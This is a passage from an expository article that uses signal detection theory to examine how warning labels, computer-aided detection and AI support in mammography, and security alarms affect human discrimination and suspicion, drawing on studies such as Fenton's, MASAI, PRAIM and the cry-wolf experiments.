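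Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added short exercises to the end of *Bad News* and a similar game. In the versions inside the games, players judged four or five headlines and learned after each whether they had been right. Players who called a real headline misleading saw a warning against too much suspicion, which included the line "sometimes a headline is just a headline". In six experiments, feedback widened the gap between people's ratings of real news and misinformation. Inside the games, this was mainly because people became better at recognising real news.

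More extreme ratings can also widen the gap between ratings of real news and misinformation, even if people get no better at telling them apart. In one experiment, some people learned that the correct rating was 1 out of 7 for misinformation and 7 for real news. Their ratings changed the most, and almost half of them later gave misinformation the lowest possible rating.

Signal detection results for three of the experiments, which Seabrooke and colleagues report, are more modest:

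| Experiment | Change in discrimination | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 2,558 players, without feedback | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.35 |
| Same experiment, with feedback | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| 419 players, all with feedback | +0.06 (not significant) | 0.00 |
| 882 players, all with feedback | +0.19 | −0.10 |

The changes are in standard deviations. Feedback seems to have done more to limit suspicion than to improve discrimination. In the last experiment, people ended up less suspicious than they began. But the comparison in the first two rows was not randomised, because the researchers collected data with and without feedback in different weeks. The other two experiments had no group without feedback. The preprint that combined 30 experiments found no significant effect of feedback on discrimination or the criterion.

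Paying people to be accurate has better support in the preprint. Such payments reward recognising true stories as well as rejecting false ones, so they give people a reason to look more carefully without encouraging them to favour either answer. A social media company can hardly pay every reader for correct judgments, but an organisation that employs reviewers could reward them for accepting sound items as well as catching flawed ones.

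### What labels do to unlabelled stories

Labels avoid the main problem with general warnings because they direct suspicion at particular stories. But fact-checkers can't label everything, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a story is true.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 5,271 people in which warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines but made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would have considered sharing about 30 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to about 16 percent for those but rose to about 36 percent for the unlabelled false ones. True headlines never carried a warning, so people could also have taken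 its absence as a sign that they were accurate.

Clayton and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind, but their finding doesn't contradict the earlier result. Their estimates of the effect on perceived accuracy were 0.02 and 0.04 points, close to the estimate of about 0.03 in an early version of the Pennycook paper. Their experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

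Believing unlabelled stories more can be reasonable. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, six of the nine headlines were false. Four of the false ones carried tags, so only two of the five untagged headlines were false, and a well-informed reader should have trusted those five considerably more than if nothing had been tagged. The absence of a label is evidence that a story is true, but its strength depends on how many false stories the fact-checkers catch.

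Suppose half of all stories are false, and fact-checkers label 30 percent of the false ones and none of the true ones. The share of false stories among the unlabelled ones falls from 50 to 41 percent. A reader with a d' of 1.5 rejects every labelled story and judges the rest as usual:

| How the reader treats unlabelled stories | False stories rejected | True stories rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
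| There are no labels | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Same criterion as without labels | 84% | 23% | 81% |
| Best criterion (c = +0.24) | 79% | 16% | 81% |
| Far too trusting (c = +1) | 58% | 4% | 77% |

The best adjustment for the missing labels is small and makes little difference to accuracy. A reader who becomes far too trusting rejects very few true stories but accepts many more of the false ones that the fact-checkers missed, which cancels the whole benefit of the labels.

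Labelling some true stories as verified can prevent this. If fact-checkers in the example also verified 30 percent of the true stories, half of the unlabelled stories would again be false, so a missing label would no longer make a story more likely to be true. In Pennycook and colleagues' sharing experiment, when some true headlines were labelled as verified, people were willing to share about 27 percent of unlabelled false headlines, slightly fewer than without any labels.

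### When the label comes from a machine

Machines can label far more stories than human fact-checkers can, but readers may not give machine labels the same weight. *Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) compared warnings attributed to fact-checkers with those attributed to machine learning, and analysed the results with signal detection theory.

In the first experiment, fact-checkers' warnings on fake news helped people identify both fake and real stories, but two kinds of machine-learning warning did not. The second experiment removed the source from each headline and added a warning with a graph of the machine's detailed results. This time the fact-checkers' warnings had no clear benefit, but the graph helped people tell fake news from real. People still trusted the graph less than the fact-checkers' warning.

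Real stories benefited in the first experiment, which is encouraging because it means people did not just become more suspicious. But the warnings appeared only on fake news, as in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, so the gains in both experiments could have come simply from people obeying the warnings.

In an experiment with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025) found that participants tended to follow wrong labels. Following a wrong warning means rejecting accurate news.

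Even an ideal reader would often reject true stories that were wrongly labelled false. Suppose half of all stories are false, and a machine labels 60 percent of the false ones and 5 percent of the true ones. About 92 percent of the labelled stories are then false. A reader with a d' of 1.5 who made the best use of the labels would reject about 82 percent of the true stories that carried one, compared with 23 percent without labels. A high rate of following wrong labels therefore doesn't prove that people trust labels too much. But wrong labels can do a lot of harm to the few true stories that receive them, so readers need some way to check the labels.

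*Fact-checking information from a large language model can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks written by an early ChatGPT model. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false political headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did.

The model's ratings of true headlines partly explain the difference. It labelled some of them false, and people then believed those headlines less. It rated many others as uncertain, which gave readers little help in recognising accurate news. The model is long out of date, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current systems.

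People also became more likely to believe false headlines when the model rated them "unsure". This resembles the implied truth effect. If a fact-checker confidently rejects most false stories, readers may be reassured by anything short of a rejection. A model that gives "unsure" ratings should therefore come with a record of how often the stories rated that way turn out to be false.

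## Do computer marks and AI scores help radiologists find disease?

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on a medical scan for a radiologist to check. Most research on it concerns mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to screen women for breast cancer. When radiologists see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests. A recall is a hit if she has cancer and a false alarm if she doesn't. A radiologist can look again at the marked place and judge it directly, unlike most people who see a warning label on a news story.

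The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology for mammograms in 1998. The early programs put up to four marks on the average scan. Because cancer is rare, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark that pointed to a cancer. In one study described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks.

### More recalls, same discrimination

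In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study that cast doubt on the software, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2008) recounted. The team analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during the study. The d' and c in this table follow from the two rates above them:

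| At the seven facilities | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| d' | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| c | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent. Radiologists recalled more women both with and without cancer, while d' hardly changed. The general warning in the opening example had the same effect. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

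Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the hit rate is uncertain. A rough 95 percent interval for the change in d' runs from −0.3 to +0.25, so the software could have modestly improved or modestly worsened discrimination. A separate comparison across all 43 facilities, adjusted for patient and radiologist characteristics, found worse discrimination with the software (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919). The software may not have caused that difference, because the facilities chose whether to adopt it and the before-and-after rates show no such drop. The evidence that the software made radiologists more suspicious is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsened their discrimination.

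*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a similar result from a controlled test with 19 radiologists. The test used 120 scans that radiologists had originally read as clear, including 31 from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With the computer marks, the hit rate rose from 32 to 42 percent and the false-alarm rate from 17 to 24 percent. By those figures, d' was about 0.5 with and without the marks, while c fell from 0.71 to 0.45. All 19 radiologists recalled more women with the marks.

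The software in that test marked the right place in 16 of the 31 cancers, but it also put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 scans without cancer. A radiologist could therefore learn almost nothing about whether a woman had cancer from the mere presence of a mark. Only the location of a mark could help, and most marks were in the wrong place.

The rules for using the software also pushed radiologists towards suspicion. They had to read each scan before seeing the marks, and they were not supposed to dismiss their own findings because the software had not marked them. Marks could therefore add recalls but not remove them, so the rules allowed only one of the two shifts in the contingent criterion model, the one towards suspicion.

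The reviewer in the earlier worked example could respond to the good monitor by lowering the criterion for flagged items by the best amount and leaving it at zero for the rest. The hit rate would then be 92 percent and the false-alarm rate 29 percent. Team d' would be about 1.92, compared with 2.06 if the reviewer adjusted both criteria, and the team would be much more inclined to reject items.

In *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms*, Bornefalk (2006) proposed that radiologists who know software will check the scan after them should be stricter about what they flag on their own first look. He estimated that in a study of 12,860 women, this would have prevented 15 percent of the recalls for masses (lumps) while lowering the hit rate by only about 1.5 percent in relative terms.

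That study, by Freer and Ulissey, had more encouraging results than Fenton's. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the marks raised the recall rate from 6.5 to 7.7 percent and the number of cancers found by 19.5 percent, from 41 to 49. The radiologists made about 20 recalls for each cancer they found without the marks, and about 19 for each extra cancer they found with them. If the marks had only made them more suspicious, the extra recalls should have found fewer cancers per recall than the earlier ones, so the marks probably did help them tell cancer from harmless findings in this study. However, radiologists who know they will look again with the marks may be less thorough at first, which would exaggerate the benefit.

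Later evidence from digital mammograms suggests that the software made little difference. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74 percent of screening mammograms in the United States. 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* describes a large comparison that found no difference in hit rate, specificity or the number of cancers detected.

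### One reader with software, or two readers?

Many European countries have two people read every mammogram. A British trial called CADET II tested whether one reader using software could do as well, by having the mammograms of 28,723 women read both ways. AuntMinnie reports that the single reader found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the pair found 7.06, but the share of women called back for further tests was 0.5 percentage points higher with the single reader.

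The trial didn't include single readers working without the software, so it can't show how much the marks helped. Double reading usually finds 4 to 14 percent more cancers than single reading, and the marks may have made up that difference. But a single reader can also make it up by being more suspicious, which fits the higher recall rate. Fiona Gilbert, who led the trial, recommended that another reader settle doubtful cases to keep recalls low. The result was useful for a health service short of radiologists, but it left unclear whether the marks helped readers tell cancer from non-cancer.

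*Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) compared the same radiologists with and without computer marks. The images came from DMIST, a large American trial of digital mammography. Fourteen radiologists tested one program on 300 scans, and fifteen tested another on a different 300. Half the scans in each set showed cancer. The average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with each program, but neither increase was statistically significant.

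The radiologists mostly ignored the marks. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) reports that their ratings stayed the same in about 98 percent of cases. In the test of the first program, radiologists caught only 49 percent of the cancers unaided, while the software detected 75 percent. This means that at least a quarter of all the cancers were detected by the software but missed by the average radiologist, yet the marks raised the radiologists' hit rate by only two percentage points.

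Ignoring the marks was understandable, because the two programs had false-positive rates of 79 and 77 percent. Eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly, and they were not the least experienced. Cole suggested that the marks might help people who are more easily distracted.

### Marks that stay hidden until the radiologist asks

Radiologists often look at a cancer and misjudge it. Designers originally assumed that radiologists miss cancers because they overlook them, so a mark in the right place should be enough. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* tested a system meant to help with misjudgments. Readers saw no marks at first. They could click on a place that worried them, and if the software had found something there, it showed an outline and a score for how likely the finding was to be malignant.

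Nine readers examined 120 scans, including 40 with cancers that radiologists had missed at the original screening. The share of cancers that readers found and located correctly, averaged over false-alarm rates below 10 percent, rose from 25.1 percent without the software to 34.8 percent with it. Because both figures cover the same range of false-alarm rates, suspicion alone can't explain the improvement. Reading time hardly changed.

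The readers' own judgment filtered out many of the false marks. The software had 546 false marks and 41 true ones available, a ratio of about 13 to one. On average, readers never clicked on half of the false marks and only five of the true ones, so the ratio among the marks they saw was between seven and eight to one. A low score or the absence of a mark could also reassure a reader, a use that the ordinary rules discouraged.

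The five readers who were not radiologists got most of the benefit, improving from 25.2 to 39.2 percent. The four radiologists as a group improved from 24.9 to 29.3 percent, though one of them got worse. Averaging each reader's score with the software's would have brought the radiologists to 32.7 percent. Like the people sorting dots, the radiologists seem to have gained less from the software than they could have.

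*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared hidden marks with ordinary ones. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 sets of images with each kind. Average performance was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with hidden marks, on a similar measure that covers false-alarm rates up to 20 percent. Ordinary marks made no difference. The abstract reports a significance test only for hidden marks against unaided reading, not for hidden marks against ordinary ones.

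The hidden design can't help with a cancer that the radiologist never notices, because the radiologist won't click there. It is better suited to tasks where reviewers usually find the suspicious part but have trouble judging it.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Modern AI systems produce fewer and better alerts than early programs, and tests on selected scans show clearer benefits. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which AI support raised the hit rate from 83 to 86 percent and specificity from 77 to 79 percent. d' therefore rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, with almost no change in the criterion. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes another test, in which 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI, but there was no evidence of a difference in hit rate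 or specificity.

These averages don't show what happens when the AI is mistaken. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI. The radiologists rated each scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to very probably cancer. The suggestions were right for all ten practice scans, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

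| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the two results by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly.

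The results are consistent with radiologists shifting their criterion toward the advice on each case. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Experienced radiologists were also swayed, but less, perhaps because they have stronger evidence of their own to weigh against the advice.

But the experiment can't show whether the advice did more good than harm, because the radiologists did not also rate the scans without it. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65 percent of scans correctly on their own, for example, suggestions that are wrong 30 percent of the time would lower that to 62 percent. Suggestions that are wrong only 10 percent of the time would raise it to 74 percent, if the radiologists followed them just as readily.

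AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined scans first without AI, then with a commercial AI six weeks later. On 14 scans where the AI missed the cancer, the median hit rate fell from 71 to 39 percent with AI. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on those scans, which suggests that readers may also have searched them less carefully.

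On 14 healthy scans that the AI marked wrongly, readers made fewer false alarms with the AI than when working alone, and their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. If they had simply followed the marks, it should have fallen. The scores shown with the marks may explain this. The AI marked any place that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers may have taken a low score to mean that disease was unlikely. On one healthy scan, six of the ten readers wrongly marked disease when working alone, but only two did after the AI displayed scores of 35 and 10 percent.

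Readers found less disease where the AI marked nothing and raised fewer false alarms where its marks were false. Both changes suggest less suspicion. Practice could also have contributed, because everyone read with the AI second. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 test scans, far more than in normal use, so this experiment can't measure net benefit either.

Similar problems appear outside breast screening. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays. Its feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students looking at X-rays that showed an injury or disease. If students improved only on normal X-rays, the AI may have made them more likely to say "normal" rather than better at telling normal X-rays from abnormal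 ones.

### Does a list full of cancers make radiologists more suspicious?

AI can also triage scans, sorting them before anyone reads them. If radiologists then read mainly the scans that the AI flags as suspicious, cancer will be more common among them than in the full set, and the radiologists may adjust their criterion.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested an extreme case. Three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They didn't know the proportion. They read all the scans without AI, then again with AI at least six weeks later. These are the results after two readers had discussed any scan that either found suspicious:

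| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in normal screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | +0.93 |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | +0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | +0.63 |

The study radiologists were far more suspicious than the original radiologists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was on the list and lowered their threshold for recall without noticing, which would be a reasonable response to the higher base rate. But the base rate may not explain the whole shift. A needless recall in an experiment harms no patient, which may also have made them more willing to recall, and nobody read an ordinary list under the same conditions to separate the two effects.

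The study radiologists were also worse than the original screening radiologists at telling women with the disease from women without it. The original radiologists had older images, biopsy histories and reports of symptoms that the study radiologists lacked. The original radiologists' recalls also helped determine which women were diagnosed, which makes their hit rate look better.

The AI moved the study radiologists about halfway towards its own, stricter criterion for calling a case suspicious. In their individual readings, they changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to clear and only six in the other direction. After discussion, they missed 23 more cancers than before but made 71 fewer false alarms. Despite the extra missed cancers, they became better overall at telling cancers from other cases, with team d' rising from 1.33 to 1.75. They were still worse at this than the AI alone.

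Real triage changes the base rate much less than this experiment did. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4 percent of women have cancer, removing half of the scans raises the proportion among the remaining scans to 0.8 percent. For a radiologist with a d' of 2.4, doubling the base rate lowers the best criterion by about 0.3. In the experiment, the criterion (c) differed by 1.15 between the original radiologists and the study radiologists without AI.

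Wolfe adds that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. This could matter more for scans that the AI rates as safe. If radiologists still read those scans, they will see almost no cancers and may stop expecting any.

### What the large screening studies found

Two large studies have tested modern AI in real screening programmes. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. PRAIM followed about 462,000 women in Germany, where radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI.

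| | MASAI, standard | MASAI, with AI | PRAIM, standard | PRAIM, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20 | 22 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 15 | 15 | 32.6 | 30.7 |

(The MASAI recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The PRAIM figures are adjusted for differences between the groups, and its false alarms are recalls minus cancers.)

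Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final MASAI results. The hit rate was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so d' rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Radiologists with AI missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms, a much better result than the trade-off Fenton's team found. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

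These hit rates depend on which cancers count as missed. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next screening. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught unusually early, while others may never have caused harm, so finding them would have had little benefit. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers, or deaths from breast cancer.

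*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which reports the PRAIM study, found 17.6 percent more cancers detected and 2.5 percent fewer recalls with AI. AI may therefore have reduced both missed cancers and false alarms, but the fall in recalls was small enough to be due to chance and depended on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without it. The unadjusted groups were not comparable because some radiologists used the AI software to get through scans it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

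More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancers rose less, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and the increase was not statistically significant. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so nobody can calculate its hit rates.

### How much comes from triage, and how much from marks?

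MASAI can't show whether the AI's marks helped radiologists find more cancers, because the AI's scores also determined how many radiologists read each scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious places for the radiologists. Triage clearly accounts for the lower workload, but the extra cancers found could have come from the marks, from the extra attention to high-risk scans, or from both.

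The AI in PRAIM labelled about 57 percent of scans "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these scans clear, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The total adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000, so the alerts may explain most of it. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway, so 0.8 is an upper estimate of the alerts' contribution.

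Like the early programs, the safety net appears only after the radiologist has read the scan. The main difference is that it interrupts much less often. Radiologists saw an alert on fewer than 1 percent of scans, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. This fits the results for the strict alarm in the chemical-plant experiment. Some of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may have marked real cancers, which only follow-up can reveal.

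There is less evidence that the "normal" labels improved radiologists' decisions. The AI assessed every scan in the study but showed its results only to radiologists who used its software, so we can compare "normal" scans when the label was visible and when it was hidden. Radiologists recalled 1.2 percent of the women with these scans when they could see the label and 1.1 percent when they couldn't. They found fewer cancers among the scans when the label was visible, 0.13 per 1,000 compared with 0.23. If the label caused that difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the safety net helped them find. But these are small, unadjusted numbers from different groups of radiologists.

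The "normal" labels could prevent many more false alarms if radiologists didn't read the scans that received them. In the AI group, radiologists made 1,905 recalls from these scans and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six on the other scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI had cleared every "normal" scan by itself, screening would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than standard reading, with 15 percent fewer recalls and 57 percent less reading.

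Hospitals can also keep the AI's results separate from the radiologists' readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. Scans that the AI flagged went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI plus one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4 percent fewer recalls. A hospital can therefore benefit from an AI's information without letting the AI's mistakes influence the radiologist's first judgment.

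Evidence also suggests that AI can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, cites a non-randomised study in which radiologists with AI support found 17 percent more cancers, raised 32 percent fewer false alarms and did 34 percent less reading.

All of these studies measure how well people perform while the AI is available. Sánchez also reviews research on colonoscopy, in which software marks possible growths on live video of the bowel. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with the marks and 40.4 percent without them. But in a before-and-after study, the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors began using AI routinely. This rate counts only correct detections, so we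 can't tell from it whether doctors lost skill or began to require stronger evidence before identifying a growth.

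## Do security alerts help people catch rare threats?

Screening finds cancer in about six of every 1,000 women, and threats in airport baggage, email and network traffic are often even rarer. When threats are this rare, most flags are wrong, even from a good monitor.

Take the good monitor from the earlier example, which flags 80 percent of bad items and 20 percent of sound ones. When half of all items were bad, 80 percent of its flags were right. If only 1 percent are bad, 10,000 items contain 100 threats. The monitor flags 80 of them along with 1,980 harmless items, so about 4 percent of its flags are right. The table compares it with two alternatives:

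| Monitor | Threats flagged (out of 100) | Harmless items flagged (out of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor (d' of 1.68) | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Same monitor with a stricter cutoff | 26 | 99 | 21% |
| Much better monitor (d' of 3.17) | 80 | 99 | 45% |

The good monitor tells threats from harmless items as well as it did before, and its flags still multiply the odds of a threat by four. But threats are so rare that a flagged item is still unlikely to be one. With the stricter cutoff, one flag in five is right, but the monitor misses three quarters of the threats. Even the much better monitor's flags would be right only 7 percent of the time if one item in 1,000 were a threat.

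Intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for signs of attack, have this problem. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, report that more than 90 percent of these systems' alarms are typically false, and for many systems the figure is 99 percent. They cite Stefan Axelsson, who argued in 2000 that attacks are so rare among normal traffic that a system must be extraordinarily accurate to perform acceptably. (Security researchers often call the share of alarms that are false the "false alarm rate". Here the term keeps its earlier meaning, the share of harmless items that someone or something wrongly rejects.)

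For a reviewer who learns about the good monitor from experience, only one flag in 26 points to a threat on average, and about one such reviewer in seven would find no threat among the first 50 flags. Someone who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 96 percent of the time. But if a check always reveals the truth, checking flags is still worthwhile when missing a threat is more than about 26 times as bad as doing a check. Missing a bomb in a suitcase is easily that bad, but missing a nuisance email may not be.

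### When do people stop responding to alarms?

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in a simulated chemical plant like the one described earlier. Their alarm system flagged 80 percent of faulty containers and 40 percent of sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers to create five versions of the task, in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were correct.

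In the first experiment, 56 students had to act on each alarm or ignore it, and could not inspect the container. They acted on nearly all alarms when 70 or 90 percent were right, but eventually acted on about 16 percent when 10 percent were right. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all.

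These students couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, so they could only change how readily they acted on them. They lost as many points for ignoring a true alarm as for acting on a false one, so the best policy was to ignore alarms that were usually false, which also left more time for their other task. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a reasonable change in how readily people act rather than a failure of attention.

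The result was very different in the second experiment, where 80 students could open an image that showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other task. Even when only 10 percent of alarms were right, the students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. They made the correct decision on 98 percent of those alarms. When 70 or 90 percent of alarms were right, they made the correct decision on only 82 and 87 percent respectively, because they acted on many alarms without checking.

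All this checking took time away from the other task. Where half or fewer of the alarms were right, people completed about 60 chemical orders each, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. But the cry-wolf effect didn't return in a third experiment with slower checks of about 14 seconds each, where only three of 60 people ignored more than 80 percent of their alarms.

These experiments suggest that people will tolerate a great many false alarms if they can quickly check which ones are real. However, the main part of each experiment lasted less than half an hour, so the results can't show how people respond when they handle alarms, or approval requests from AI agents, every working day. A fourth experiment, which added another task, showed that the benefit of being able to check depended on how much else people had to do. Manzey and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bliss and Dunn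 in which a heavier workload made the cry-wolf effect much stronger.

### Acting on a flag and trusting its absence

False alarms may also change how people treat items without a flag. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguished compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (holding back when there is no alert). An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that trust in a warning system has these two parts.

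The contingent criterion model measures compliance as how far reviewers lower their criterion for flagged items, compared with working alone, and reliance as how far they raise it for unflagged ones. In the earlier worked example, the best value for both was 0.92. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often flags are right, and reliance only on how often unflagged items are harmless. A monitor's false alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and its misses should weaken reliance.

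False alarms can weaken both compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting an all-clear). *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, tested 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. In some blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") came before each image. Two groups had red cues that were right 90 percent of the time, but green cues were right 75 percent of the time for one group and 95 percent for the other. Compliance with the red cues did not differ significantly between these groups.

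The other two groups had green cues that were right 90 percent of the time, so both should have relied on them equally. But where red cues were right only 75 percent of the time, people did not rely on the green ones, and were as ready to report a threat after a green cue as they were with no cue. Where red cues were right 95 percent of the time, people relied on the green ones. Each group had only 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of wrong green cues on compliance.

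The cues' effect on team discrimination depended on their quality:

| d' of the cues alone | d' without cues (first and third blocks) | d' with cues (second and fourth blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 0.98, 1.41 | 1.64, 1.46 |
| 3.03 | 0.88, 1.18 | 2.05, 2.39 |

The better cues clearly helped. The weaker ones seemed to help at first, but once people had practised, they did about as well without them. With either kind, people would have done better by copying the cues, which fits the earlier experiments on sorting dots.

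A monitor with many false alarms can even leave people worse at the task than they would be alone. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. Some students worked without an aid, and the rest had one of three automated alarms:

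| Alarm | d' | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.8 seconds |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.4 seconds |
| Missed 32 of the 40 failures, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.9 seconds |
| Caught all 40 failures, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.9 seconds |

The criterion did not differ significantly between groups, but d' was clearly lower with the alarm that gave many false alarms than with no alarm. That alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so most of the difference must reflect how well people judged the gauge after it sounded. They agreed with about a third of the false alarms. They also controlled the joystick worse than people with no alarm, even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they could have left it to the alarm.

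This is the clearest evidence here that false alarms can damage discrimination itself, though each group had only about eight people. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. But in the digit experiment, people learned after every image whether the cue had been right, so a difference in how noticeable the errors were can't easily explain that result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so anything that lowers their trust in a system makes them stop relying on it when it raises no alarm.

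Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, people left unflagged containers alone even when 90 percent of alarms were false. Perhaps this was because they couldn't inspect the containers, so they would have been guessing if they overruled a green light. False alarms may make people more likely to check for themselves when they can.

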